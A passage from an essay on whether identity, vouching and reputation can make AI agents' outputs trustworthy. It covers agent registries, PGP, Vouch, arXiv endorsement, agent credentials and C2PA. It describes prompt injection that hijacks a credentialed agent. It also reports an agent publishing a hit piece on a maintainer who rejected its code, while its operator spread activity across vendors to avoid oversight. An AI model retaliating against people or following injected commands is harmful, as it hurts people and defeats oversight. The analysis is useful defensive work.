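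A log of AI agents' identities would have the same kind of reader as a certificate log. If an impostor registered an agent in a bank's name, the bank would know that it hadn't registered the agent itself. It would also have a strong reason to check the log, because the impostor could defraud its customers.

### Proposals to log agents and models

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe such a log in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. An agent's name would combine a version number with a web domain, as in "ans://v1.0.0.invoices.example.com". A registration authority would check that the operator controls the domain, issue a certificate for the name and record the registration in a Merkle tree. In their example, a company's payment agent has to decide whether to send $50,000 to what appears to be a supplier's invoicing agent. If an intruder at the registration authority had registered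 a false agent under the supplier's domain, the supplier could find it in the log.

A fraudster could instead register an agent under a domain they own that looks similar to the supplier's. The supplier could search the log for such names, but the entry would be correct, like the certificate of a phishing site.

The proposal also lets clients choose not to check the log, the same gap that made the discovery of Fina's certificates a matter of luck. Only the highest of the three levels of verification includes this check. When a client that normally checks the log can't reach it, the client falls back to a lower level and records the downgrade. An attacker who could block the connection to the log could therefore avoid the check, and the record might not help if the money was already gone.

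Operators are supposed to register a new version whenever they change an agent's software. If an operator replaces the model without registering the change, the log still shows the old version. Only the operator knows that the entry is out of date, and it may have a reason to hide this. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on the running software to future work. They also acknowledge that one company might run both the registration authority and the log, and could then forge entries. They suggest publishing the log's top hash on an independent ledger, which would make it hard to rewrite old entries but would not prevent new false ones.

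The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing as an internet standard, and its April 2026 version was due to expire in October. Some companies have gone ahead without waiting for a standard. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes the domain registrar's own agent registry, which also uses a Merkle tree. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes similar logs that record when someone creates, changes or revokes an agent's identity.

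Other designs concentrate on what a developer has released. In *AgentHub* (2025), a registry stores the description of each agent version under its hash, so a user who downloads the description can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered it. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026), a proposed internet standard, sets out a general design for logging signed statements about products in a supply chain. A model developer could use it to publish the hash of each model it releases. Customers could then check that they had received the same file as everyone else, and the developer could spot releases falsely logged in its name, but the log would not show whether the model was any good.

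### Logging what agents do

*Right to History* (2026) proposes recording agents' actions in the same kind of Merkle tree that Certificate Transparency uses for certificates. Such a record could settle some disputes, because an operator could not later delete an action from it without detection. But the record would be only as accurate as its entries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions, and explains that a signature only commits the company to the record and does not prove that the action happened.

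Some of these records would be read by someone who knows whether they are true. If an agent reports that a customer ordered 500 chairs, the customer can confirm or deny it, and a person quoted by an agent can usually say whether the quotation is genuine. But a log of security reports would show only which agent made each report and when, so maintainers like curl's would still have to test the reports.

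A public log of everything an agent writes would expose its users' private information. An operator could publish only hashes of the outputs, but then outsiders could not read the outputs to find mistakes.

Logging is more useful for outputs that people can check later. If a forecasting agent logs its predictions before an election, everyone can see afterward how it did, and the operator can't quietly drop the failures. A log of medical answers would give much weaker evidence of an agent's record, because a reputation can reflect only the failures that someone detects.

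## PGP's web of trust and its return in open source

Browsers rely on certificate authorities to link keys to names. PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, lets users vouch for one another's keys. Someone who has checked that a key belongs to Mira signs it, and people who trust the signer can accept Mira's key. This web of trust worked in small communities, such as the developers of the free operating system Debian, but it never connected more than a small share of PGP users. In 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto revived the idea with Vouch, a tool that lets open-source projects turn away contributors no trusted member has vouched for.

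### Two judgements about a key

PGP users judge whether a key belongs to the person it names (validity) and, separately, whether that person is careful when vouching for others (owner trust). An honest friend who signs every key he sees deserves no owner trust, even if his own key is certainly valid.

A signature on a key is usually public and normally expresses only the signer's judgement that the key is valid. Owner trust ratings stay on each user's computer. *Rethinking OpenPGP PKI and OpenPGP Public Keyserver* therefore calls the public network of signatures a "web of certificates" rather than a web of trust. PGP users can also publicly recommend someone as a careful signer by using a special trust signature.

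GnuPG, a free program that follows the PGP standard, combines the two judgements. The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains that GnuPG accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it. By default, the chain of signatures back to the user's own key can have at most five steps.

Suppose Nadia, who maintains a software project, has met Ben, Chloe, David and Elif and signed their keys. She fully trusts Ben to check keys carefully and marginally trusts the other three.

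| Key | Signed by | Does Nadia's software accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Farah's | Ben | Yes, one fully trusted signature is enough |
| Goran's | Chloe, David and Elif | Yes, three marginally trusted signatures are enough |
| Hana's | Chloe and David | No, it needs one more |
| Mira's | Farah | No, Nadia has not rated Farah |

Ben's signature shows Nadia that Farah's key belongs to Farah, but not that Farah checks other people's keys properly. Nadia's software therefore ignores Farah's signature on Mira's key until Nadia rates how far she trusts Farah to check keys. If Nadia rates Farah as fully trusted, the software will accept Mira's key through a three-step chain from Nadia to Ben to Farah to Mira.

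Requiring three signatures helps most when the signers make their mistakes independently. If Chloe, David and Elif would each independently accept an impostor one time in 20, all three would do so one time in 8,000. But if they all checked the same forged passport, the second and third signatures add little.

The rule also counts keys rather than people. In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) asked a mailing list about giving marginal trust to every key in the world and requiring a certain number of signatures, so that an impostor would have to deceive that many people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a PGP developer, replied that one person can hold many keys and sign with all of them.

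### What happened at scale

Many people found PGP too hard to use. For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar asked 12 people to send a signed and encrypted message to the members of a political campaign team. Only four managed it within 90 minutes, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. The difference between trust and validity still confuses people. In *How to setup trust?*, a message to a GnuPG mailing list, a user wonders which of the two the word "unknown" beside a key refers to.

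Few users joined the web. Alexander Ulrich and colleagues, in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2011), analysed about 2.7 million keys from public key servers, which store keys for anyone to download. Only about 45,000 keys, or less than 2%, belonged to the largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other. *Trust transitivity in social networks* (2010) found an average of 7.58 signatures per key in a similar group of about 40,000 keys, while many keys outside it had none. Even inside such a group, a chain of signatures helps Nadia only if it is short enough and she trusts the people along it to check keys.

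The core also depended heavily on its best-connected keys. *Macro- and micro-structure of trust networks* simulated removing the keys with the most signatures, and the largest cluster broke up faster than a comparable random network did. But Ulrich and colleagues, using newer data, found that these keys mattered less to keeping the network connected than earlier research had suggested.

The information in the network also went out of date. According to *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016), about 40% of the email addresses on its keys were unreachable. A key with an unreachable address may still belong to the person it names, and its old signatures remain. Revoking a key is also difficult, because a user who loses a secret key usually can't cancel the matching public key without a revocation statement prepared in advance. Even with one, the cancellation reaches only people whose software downloads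 the key again.

Public signatures also expose social ties, because a signature suggests that two people have met. Ulrich and colleagues matched clusters of keys to real social groups. If a journalist's confidential source signs the journalist's key and uploads the signature, anyone can see the connection.

In June 2019 somebody attacked the key servers by adding tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of Gillmor and another PGP developer, Robert J. Hansen. Importing such a key could make GnuPG unusable. The servers let anyone add a signature to anyone else's key, and they never deleted anything because they were designed to stop governments from removing keys. Certificate Transparency logs never delete entries either, but they accept only certificates from recognised authorities.

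GnuPG's developers responded by making it ignore other people's signatures when it downloads a key from a server. A newer key server, keys.openpgp.org, also stopped distributing such signatures without the key owner's consent. These changes protected users from flooding but also cut off their main way of finding the signatures that make up the web of trust.

### Problems with the idea and with the software

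Better software can fix some of these problems. A key server can reject junk signatures, and messaging apps such as Signal encrypt messages without requiring users to understand keys. But Signal made encryption easy partly by doing without a web of trust. Its servers supply the keys, and users who want more certainty can compare a code with their contact. Other programs store the first key they receive for a contact and warn the user if it changes.

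Some problems would remain even with perfect software. Strangers need a chain of acquaintances between them, and users have to judge whether people they may barely know check identities carefully. Publishing the signatures helps strangers find a chain but reveals who knows whom. Most people who want to send an encrypted message have little reason to do this work.

Debian's developers had a better reason, because Debian's servers reject any package they upload without a signature from an approved key. Many developers also meet at conferences, where they can check one another's identity documents.

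At Debian, a signature from an existing developer helps establish an applicant's identity but does not make the applicant a developer. The applicant also needs a recommendation, and Debian examines their technical skills and their understanding of the project's rules. Administrators then add the applicant's key to an official list, and they can remove it later. Vouching worked at Debian alongside a shared purpose, a separate test of competence and a maintained central list.

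### Hashimoto's Vouch

Hashimoto leads Ghostty, a free terminal program. Outsiders propose changes to such projects through pull requests, which maintainers review and merge or reject. He said in SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* that before AI he might get one bad pull request every six months, and now it felt like one every other week. He first required contributors to disclose AI use. Ghostty then restricted AI-written contributions from outsiders to problems the maintainers had already accepted, and banned people who submitted bad AI-generated work.

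Vouch followed in February 2026. mitchellh's *Vouch* (2026), the documentation published under Hashimoto's username, explains how it works:

1. A project keeps a public text file with one username per line.
2. A member with sufficient permissions adds a contributor by writing "vouch" in a comment.
3. When someone opens a pull request, the software looks for their name in the file. It can automatically close the request if the name is missing.
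4. Members can also "denounce" someone, which adds the name with a minus sign and, if they wish, a reason.

Each project decides what someone must do to earn a vouch and what the vouch allows them to do. A milder setting lets strangers contribute and blocks only those the project has denounced. A project can withdraw a vouch by deleting one line, which is far easier than telling everyone who holds a copy of a PGP key that it has been revoked.

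Projects can also read one another's lists. Hashimoto hopes that a vouch or denunciation in one project will eventually have effects in others. Good contributors would not have to introduce themselves repeatedly, but one maintainer's mistake or grudge could shut someone out of many projects. PGP has no equivalent of a denunciation, since a user can only sign a key or leave it unsigned.

Eleven days after Hashimoto created Vouch, 3,024 GitHub users had starred it, which is similar to bookmarking it and shows interest rather than use. Ghostty uses Vouch, and a member of the Plone community asked in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs* whether one of Plone's projects planned to use it too. The documentation still described the system as experimental in February. No published study appears to have measured how much bad code Vouch keeps out or how many good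 contributors it turns away.

Some projects have gone further than Vouch. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) reports that the browser project Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June 2026.

### Blocking offenders or admitting members

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) gives some idea of what Vouch could achieve. The researchers searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop" or something similar, and found 1,786 from 1,074 accounts in 76 projects. The true number is probably much higher, because many maintainers reject bad work without labelling it.

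Judging by these figures, denouncing offenders would help only a little. If all the projects had shared one list and blocked each account right after its first slop pull request, they would still have received 1,074 of the 1,786 slop pull requests, one from each account. Blocking could therefore have prevented at most 40% of them, and less if people opened new accounts. Requiring a vouch first could have stopped nearly all of them, if few of the accounts had one.

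But requiring a vouch also keeps out strangers who would contribute good work. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compared pull requests to 294 popular projects in 2025 with a forecast based on the previous two years. Maintainers merged roughly 41% of pull requests from people who contributed to a project only once, 18% below the forecast of roughly 50%. The comparison can't show how much of this gap was due to AI. Still, a project that refused all strangers would have lost the pull requests that maintainers merged.

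How much that loss matters depends on what the strangers might do later. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research in which casual contributors made up about 49% of contributors but only 1.7% of commits (recorded changes to the code). A project could therefore lose nearly half its contributors but hardly any of its current work. However, regular contributors usually start with one small change, and a newcomer who knows nobody in the project may struggle to get a vouch without first showing some code.

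Maintainers already judge people as well as code. Raskin and colleagues found 82 cases in which a maintainer cited the author's profile as a reason for closing or marking a pull request, for example because a new account had opened several in a short time. In 117 cases the only reason was that the work looked AI-made. A public list of vouched contributors at least lets newcomers know in advance that they need a vouch.

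### Endorsement and the monthly cap at arXiv

arXiv, a server where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields share papers before peer review, has its own form of vouching. A new author used to qualify with an email address from a recognised university or research institute. Since 21 January 2026 that is no longer enough. In mathematics, for example, *Math Endorsement* says an author can qualify automatically with an institutional address and a claimed paper that a co-author has already submitted. Other newcomers need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field.

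arXiv endorsers should know the applicant or look at the paper, but they don't have to read it closely or check that it is correct. They mainly confirm that the paper suits the subject and that its author knows the basics of the field. arXiv keeps endorsements private, which avoids PGP's problem of exposing social ties but also prevents outsiders from seeing who endorsed whom.

arXiv uses a weak version of source-based trust, since volunteer moderators still look at the papers. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says that papers by established authors with a clean record usually pass unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look.

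Endorsement controls who can submit papers, but not how many they submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI has removed the practical limit on how quickly authors can produce papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. On 1 October, arXiv temporarily limited everyone to two new submissions a month.

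Submissions still rose after the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. Monthly growth had averaged just under 3% over the previous two years, so the cap had no obvious effect on the total. But one month is too little to judge by, and the number might have been even higher without the cap. The cap also can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

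Research groups can easily get around the cap. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. A researcher who works alone can't do this.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties how much science arXiv can publish to its volunteers' time, when AI tools let researchers produce real results faster. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The cap treats a careful author with three good papers the same as someone who generates three bad ones, even though arXiv has records that could help tell them apart. But giving established authors a higher limit would reward a record that many of them built before they used AI.

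arXiv also punishes carelessness. Authors face a one-year ban if it finds indisputable evidence of certain faults, such as references that an AI invented. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it on a large scale.

### What a vouch covers

Someone who signs a PGP key vouches for its owner's identity, while an arXiv endorser vouches, roughly, for a person's membership of a research community. Vouch entries vary in meaning because each project sets its own standard. One project might vouch for someone after a sensible comment and another only after ten good pull requests, yet both entries look the same in a shared list.

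Merging the lists makes this problem worse. In February 2026 a programmer announced *Show HN: A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, which collects projects' lists and gives each user a score. Vouches from projects with more stars count for more, and the programmer planned to let projects approve contributors automatically based on their scores. But a project's popularity doesn't show how carefully its members vouch. A score also hides what each project meant by its vouch, so a maintainer can't tell whether a contributor earned it by writing difficult code or correcting spelling.

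A good contributor may be a poor judge of others, so PGP separates validity from owner trust. Hashimoto has since added a similar distinction to Vouch by letting a project keep a second list of people who may vouch for others. The project can then accept someone's code without letting them admit others.

Neither list shows how good a contributor's next AI-assisted submission will be. Someone who earned a vouch with code they wrote and understood may later submit an AI agent's work without reading it. The name on the account is still correct, but that person no longer determines the quality of the code, so the third premise of the argument for source-based trust fails.

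*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* reports signs that this risk extends to regular contributors. The 294 projects received about 520 more pull requests a week in 2025 than forecast, and about 497 of those came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once. The share of regulars' pull requests that maintainers merged also fell, though by only 3.5%. Not all of these people would have had someone to vouch for them, and some of the extra work was surely good. But a system that admits familiar contributors would probably have let most of the increase through.

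The same study asked 229 open-source practitioners which defences they were likely to adopt. Only 39% chose verified identity or endorsement by trusted members, while 67% would ask contributors to show that they understand what they submitted and 73% would tighten automated tests. The two more popular measures apply to each new submission, including those from people the project already trusts.

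## What is identified when an AI agent is identified

The third premise of the argument for source-based trust is that the recipient verifies the identity of whatever determines the output's quality. This is true for a programmer who writes all their own code, but usually not for an AI agent. The credentials that companies are now developing mostly identify an agent's operator, the program it runs as, or the user it works for. The quality of the agent's work depends more directly on the model, its instructions and what it has just read, all of which can change while the credential stays valid.

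### Five things an agent's identity could refer to

Suppose Omar asks an AI agent to book him a flight. A company called Tripwell operates the agent, using a language model made by another company. The model decides which websites to visit and what to enter there, and Tripwell's software carries out those decisions. The airline that receives the booking might want to know about any of five things.

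| Layer | What a credential could prove | What could change while it stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A particular model chose the action | The instructions, the tools and the text the model has read |
| Running instance | The request came from one particular session | What the agent reads and remembers as the session goes on |
| Instructions and tools | The agent started with a certain set of both | The model, the data the tools return, and any instructions the agent can edit |
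| Operator | The request came from Tripwell | Everything about how the agent works |
| User | Omar authorised the agent, within certain limits | Everything about how the agent works |

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifying the instance, which is roughly one chat session. They argue that two sessions with the same system can behave differently because of the user's instructions, an attack or a malfunction. Their ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as the system's documentation or a list of past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find that plane's maintenance history.

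Before relying on such an ID, a recipient needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that its stated author wrote it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Otherwise a fraudster could copy a reputable agent's ID and attach it to their own agent. Digital signatures and encrypted connections can help establish all three, but the recipient must still trust that the author described the agent accurately.

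The comparison with aircraft is limited because a plane flies for decades, while a chat session may last a few minutes and have no history. Suppose Tripwell's agent completes 10,000 tasks in a year, spread evenly over 20 software versions and 50 types of request, or ten tasks for each combination. Even if all ten went well, the true failure rate for that combination could plausibly be as high as 26%, because an agent with that failure rate would still succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The full record is long enough to give a precise average, but that average covers a thousand different combinations. Defining the agent's identity more narrowly describes the source of an output better but leaves a shorter record to judge it by.

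### Signed web requests

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their internet addresses or by a name that the visitor's software sends, which anyone can copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a more reliable method, known as Web Bot Auth. They work at Cloudflare and Google. For Tripwell, the method would work like this:

1. Tripwell publishes a public key at a fixed address on its website.
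2. When the agent opens a page on the airline's site, Tripwell's software signs parts of the request and includes the address of the key.
3. The airline's server fetches the key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.

The airline can recognise the same visitor next time, even if Tripwell has replaced its key, because the address stays the same. But a valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

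The signature may not cover what the agent writes. It must cover the website's domain name or the page's full address, along with some details such as an expiry time. It doesn't have to cover the body of the request, which would contain a completed form or a posted comment. Operators can add a hash of the body to the signed parts, but Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Without the hash, the airline can authenticate the agent's visit but not the booking details it submits.

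### Tokens for delegated authority

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that it has become common for people to give an agent their password, and that businesses may then be unable to tell the agent from its user. If Omar gave his agent his password, the airline's records would show that he had booked the flight himself.

OAuth is a standard that lets people connect an app to their online calendar without sharing their password. The user approves the connection, and the app receives a token that gives it limited permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) explains how to adapt this to agents. Tripwell's agent presents its own credential and Omar's token to a server, which issues a new token that names Omar and the agent in separate fields. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends such tokens because they record from the start who delegated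 the authority and who is using it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding more information about the agent. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token connects them and sets out what the agent may do. An airline could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using.

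South and colleagues also show how a credential could prevent bad work. In their example, a doctor's agent uses ordinary credentials to access a patient's whole file on a medical portal. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a video assessment. It adds a standard warning that it may not have used everything, but the doctor overlooks the warning. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review. Such a listing would help only if somebody had found out what the agent couldn't do and kept the description up to date.

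Tokens also can't enforce instructions that aren't in them. If Omar's token allows his agent to spend $1,000 but he tells the agent in a chat message to stay under $500, the airline will still accept an $800 booking, having correctly verified Omar, the agent and its permission to spend the money.

Identification becomes harder when agents delegate work to other agents. If Tripwell's agent passes the hotel booking to a specialist agent, the hotel needs evidence that Omar authorised Tripwell's agent and that Tripwell's agent authorised the specialist. According to *AI Identity*, no widely used token format contains a verifiable record of the whole chain of authorisation.

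One possible building block is the macaroon, a token whose holder can restrict its permissions but not expand them. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a code for the token. To add the restriction "hotels only", Tripwell's agent uses the old code as a key to compute a new code for the restriction, then passes on only the new code. The hotel specialist can't recover the old code, so it can't remove the restriction. But anyone who checks the token needs the issuer's secret key to repeat the calculation, so every checker could also forge tokens, as *AIP* (2026) points out. Public-key signatures avoid this weakness, but *AIP* notes that the tokens in one such scheme become very long as the chain grows.

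### Descriptions of agents and the programs that run them

Under A2A, a protocol from Google that lets agents work together, each agent has a "card" describing it. *AIP* notes that the identity on the card is self-declared, with no supporting evidence. A signature on the card could show who published it, but not whether the agent is as capable as described.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that identifies the program that queries the model and acts on its output. Its authors include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the identity company Okta. The design gives the program a stable identifier and credentials that expire quickly. A server can inspect the program's software, hardware and settings before issuing a credential, but the design doesn't require any particular check.

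The language model is not allowed to access the program's credentials, because an attacker could trick it into revealing them. This is sensible for security, but it means the program proves its identity without proving which model it uses.

### Where the standards stand

In late 2026 the basic tools, such as OAuth and signed web requests, were established standards, but most additions for agents were still drafts. Web Bot Auth was under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. In July it was an individual proposal, according to the status page for Meunier and Major's draft. Minutes from June (IETF, 2026) listed seven overlapping drafts on delegation alone, and participants wondered whether to combine them or whether it was too early.

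The identity specialist Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco discussed a long-standing ambiguity in OAuth, which has not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. The ambiguity matters more when an agent can create subagents, because it is unclear what information a website needs about each of them. Flanagan adds that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it.

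The meeting also included a session on tracing what agents do for their users. Kühlewind (2026) had proposed such a session in May in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the IETF declined it in July. A related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let investigators reconstruct the whole chain from what a user wanted to what an agent did.

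Such records could expose a great deal about users. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they wanted a flight that suited their medical condition and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Services could also use an agent's identifier to link one person's activities across many websites. The Web Bot Auth working group has considered a proposal for anonymous authentication as an alternative. Its July IETF agenda gave 40 minutes to that proposal and 40 to signed requests.

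*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a NIST project on agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. The project excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, at least initially. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August NIST still described the project's guidance as planned. It considered consumer agents a harder problem, because businesses have little control over how those agents identify themselves. An open-source maintainer who receives code from a stranger's agent has similarly little control.

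### Content credentials and Nikon's camera

Content credentials belong to the output itself, so they could in principle come closer to satisfying the third premise. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program creates a record that contains a hash of the file's content and can include when and how it made the file. It then signs the record with a certified key. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record of the changes.

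The signer is usually a device or a software company rather than a person. For example, when Microsoft's Copilot signs an image it generated, the signature identifies Copilot as the source but does not have to identify the user who asked for the image.

Signed records are easy to lose. Someone can strip one out deliberately, and a website may remove it when converting an image to another format. If a watermark has survived, it can sometimes lead back to a stored copy of the record.

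A signature can mislead when the signing device itself is at fault. On 27 August 2025 Nikon introduced signing for its Z6 III camera, promoting it mainly to media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack exploited the camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a picture taken with an uncertified camera, and then an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the fake, not a photograph of it on a screen.

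Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, suspended the service and later revoked every certificate it had issued. Revoking only Horshack's certificate would not have been enough, since other cameras had the same flaw. Nikon told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of origin, so honest photographers lost that proof too.

Even then, the fake could pass because, according to PetaPixel, the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his images failed, as they should have. Some cameras could also keep signing new pictures as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service. A viewer could thus have correctly identified the camera that signed a picture, even though an image generator had made it.

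### A new model behind the same name

Suppose Tripwell replaces its model with a cheaper one. Omar's token still works, the public key stays at the same address, and the program keeps its identifier, so the airline sees the same agent. The new model may be better, but the agent's track record comes from the old one.

As with the proposed public logs of agents, adding the model's name to the credential helps only if Tripwell keeps the name accurate. Evidence from secure hardware can sometimes show which software a server has loaded. That doesn't help if Tripwell rents access to a model on another company's servers, because only that company can supply the evidence, and it may be the one that changed the model.

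People who depend on an agent can instead give it the same set of test tasks every week. If it used to complete 90 of 100 tasks and now completes 70, something has almost certainly changed. But a drop from 90% to 88% would be hard to distinguish from chance without about 2,000 tasks before the change and another 2,000 after it. This method checks whether outputs are correct, so anyone who relies on an agent's identity may still need to check some of its outputs to know that the identity refers to the same thing as before.

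### An agent that obeys a web page

Agents read text written by strangers, and a language model may mistake part of that text for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by hiding commands in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. If Tripwell's agent follows such a command while looking for flights, its requests still have valid signatures and its token still names Omar. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn in their guidance that a compromised agent with too many permissions could approve payments or change contracts while its actions looked legitimate in the logs.

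Keeping the credentials away from the model doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker doesn't need to steal a key if the model can send Tripwell's software a request that uses it.

Tight permissions can limit the damage. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (El Helou et al., 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that tracks an agent's past actions and budget and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. Such a system might let an agent read private email or post in public, but not do both in one session. It would not stop a hijacked agent from booking a bad flight within Omar's budget. Omar could approve every step himself, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking.

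Booth and colleagues also want to track where an agent's prompts and data come from. A company could then block an agent from making a payment right after it reads an unknown website. This extends source-based trust to the agent's inputs, which makes sense because when an attack through a web page succeeds, whoever wrote the page determines what the agent does. However, an agent that ignored every unfamiliar source would be of little use for finding information on the web.

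### Two users of the same agent

Two programmers ask the same coding agent to fix a bug. One gives it a precise description and a test that reproduces the problem, then reads the result. The other writes "fix the crash" and submits whatever comes back. Both submissions come from the same agent, operator and model version, but the first is likely to be much better.

If the agent succeeds at 98% of 900 well-described tasks and 40% of 100 vague ones, its overall success rate is 92%. A maintainer who relied on this average would be far too confident in the second programmer's submission and slightly too cautious about the first one's.

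Here the user's record may be a better guide than the agent's, because the user describes the task and decides whether to check the answer. That gives projects such as Ghostty a reason to keep vouching for people even when agents write most of the code. But a careful programmer can sometimes be careless, and identifying users brings back the privacy problems that concern Flanagan. Chan and colleagues suggest that attaching a user's identity to an agent may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

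### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. A personal attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February and says the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

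Nobody knew who operated the AI agent that published a hit piece on Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. He argued that reputation depends on being able to trace actions to people, and that untraceable agents therefore undermine it.

The operator eventually came forward but stayed anonymous. In a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator, who said they had given the agent little guidance and had not read the attack before it appeared. They had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

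None of this account is verified. Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The agent could also edit the file that defined its personality, and the operator claimed not to know when the line "Don't stand down" was added. One name thus covered several models and a changing set of instructions.

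The agent's GitHub account gave it a stable identity and a public history, but nobody was accountable for what it did. The account later became inactive, and Shambaugh knew of nobody to seek a correction or compensation from. A rule requiring operators to identify themselves could have changed that, and might have made this operator more careful.

The maintainers had to examine the proposal to decide whether to accept the code, and knowing the operator would not have settled the question. After further discussion, they decided that the speed improvement was too fragile and too dependent on particular machines to be worth having.

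### Responsibility and quality

Only a person or an organisation, not a model version or a chat session, can pay compensation, obey a court order or lose a business licence. The operator is usually the best party to hold responsible because it runs the agent and can stop it. The user may share the blame for harmful instructions, and the model's developer for a dangerous defect. Flanagan asks who should pay if an agent exceeds its user's travel budget. A delegation token could show what the user authorised, but courts would still have to decide what each party owed.

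The quality of an agent's output depends on its model, instructions, tools and inputs, and on how difficult the task is. If Tripwell switches to a worse model, its bookings get worse, but Tripwell is still responsible for them. If a competitor runs the old model with the same instructions and tools, its bookings should be about as good as Tripwell's used to be, but the competitor is responsible for them. Knowing who operates an agent therefore establishes who is responsible for its output, but not how good that output is.

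A company that makes its own model, controls the instructions and announces every change comes closest to satisfying the third premise. Even then, a hostile web page or a careless user can spoil the result. Other operators' names can still be some guide to quality, because they choose their models and decide how thoroughly to test them. How much care they take depends partly on how much a bad result would hurt them.

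## When reputation makes honesty pay

The fourth premise of the argument for source-based trust is that a reputation predicts how an issuer will behave and gives the issuer a reason to behave well. Buyers value a good record. In one eBay experiment, they were willing to pay an established seller about 8% more than unknown sellers for similar goods. But a reputation is made up of people's judgments of past work, so it can't inform anyone or deter misconduct when nobody can tell good work from bad.

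### Revealing and deterring

A reputation can show what a source is like, and it can deter the source from misconduct. If a translator's last 200 translations were accurate, the next one probably will be too, even if she never thinks about her reputation. But her reputation deters her from doing bad work only if she expects to lose clients over it and cares about losing them.

A firm's record doesn't always match its current incentive to be honest. A new firm with no record may work carefully because it hopes to build one. A firm with a long, clean record may still cheat when it stands to gain more than it ever could before.

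### How large a gain a reputation can deter

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied markets where buyers can't judge quality before they buy and no court enforces the seller's promises. They assumed that buyers know who made each product, that everyone soon hears when a seller cheats, and that a seller who cheats can't return under a new name.

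Suppose Tripwell, the company that runs Omar's booking agent, earns an extra profit π every quarter because customers trust it. It could save g this quarter by skipping the tests on its agent. Customers would notice with probability q, and if they do, they all leave for good. Profit next quarter is worth a fraction δ of the same profit today.

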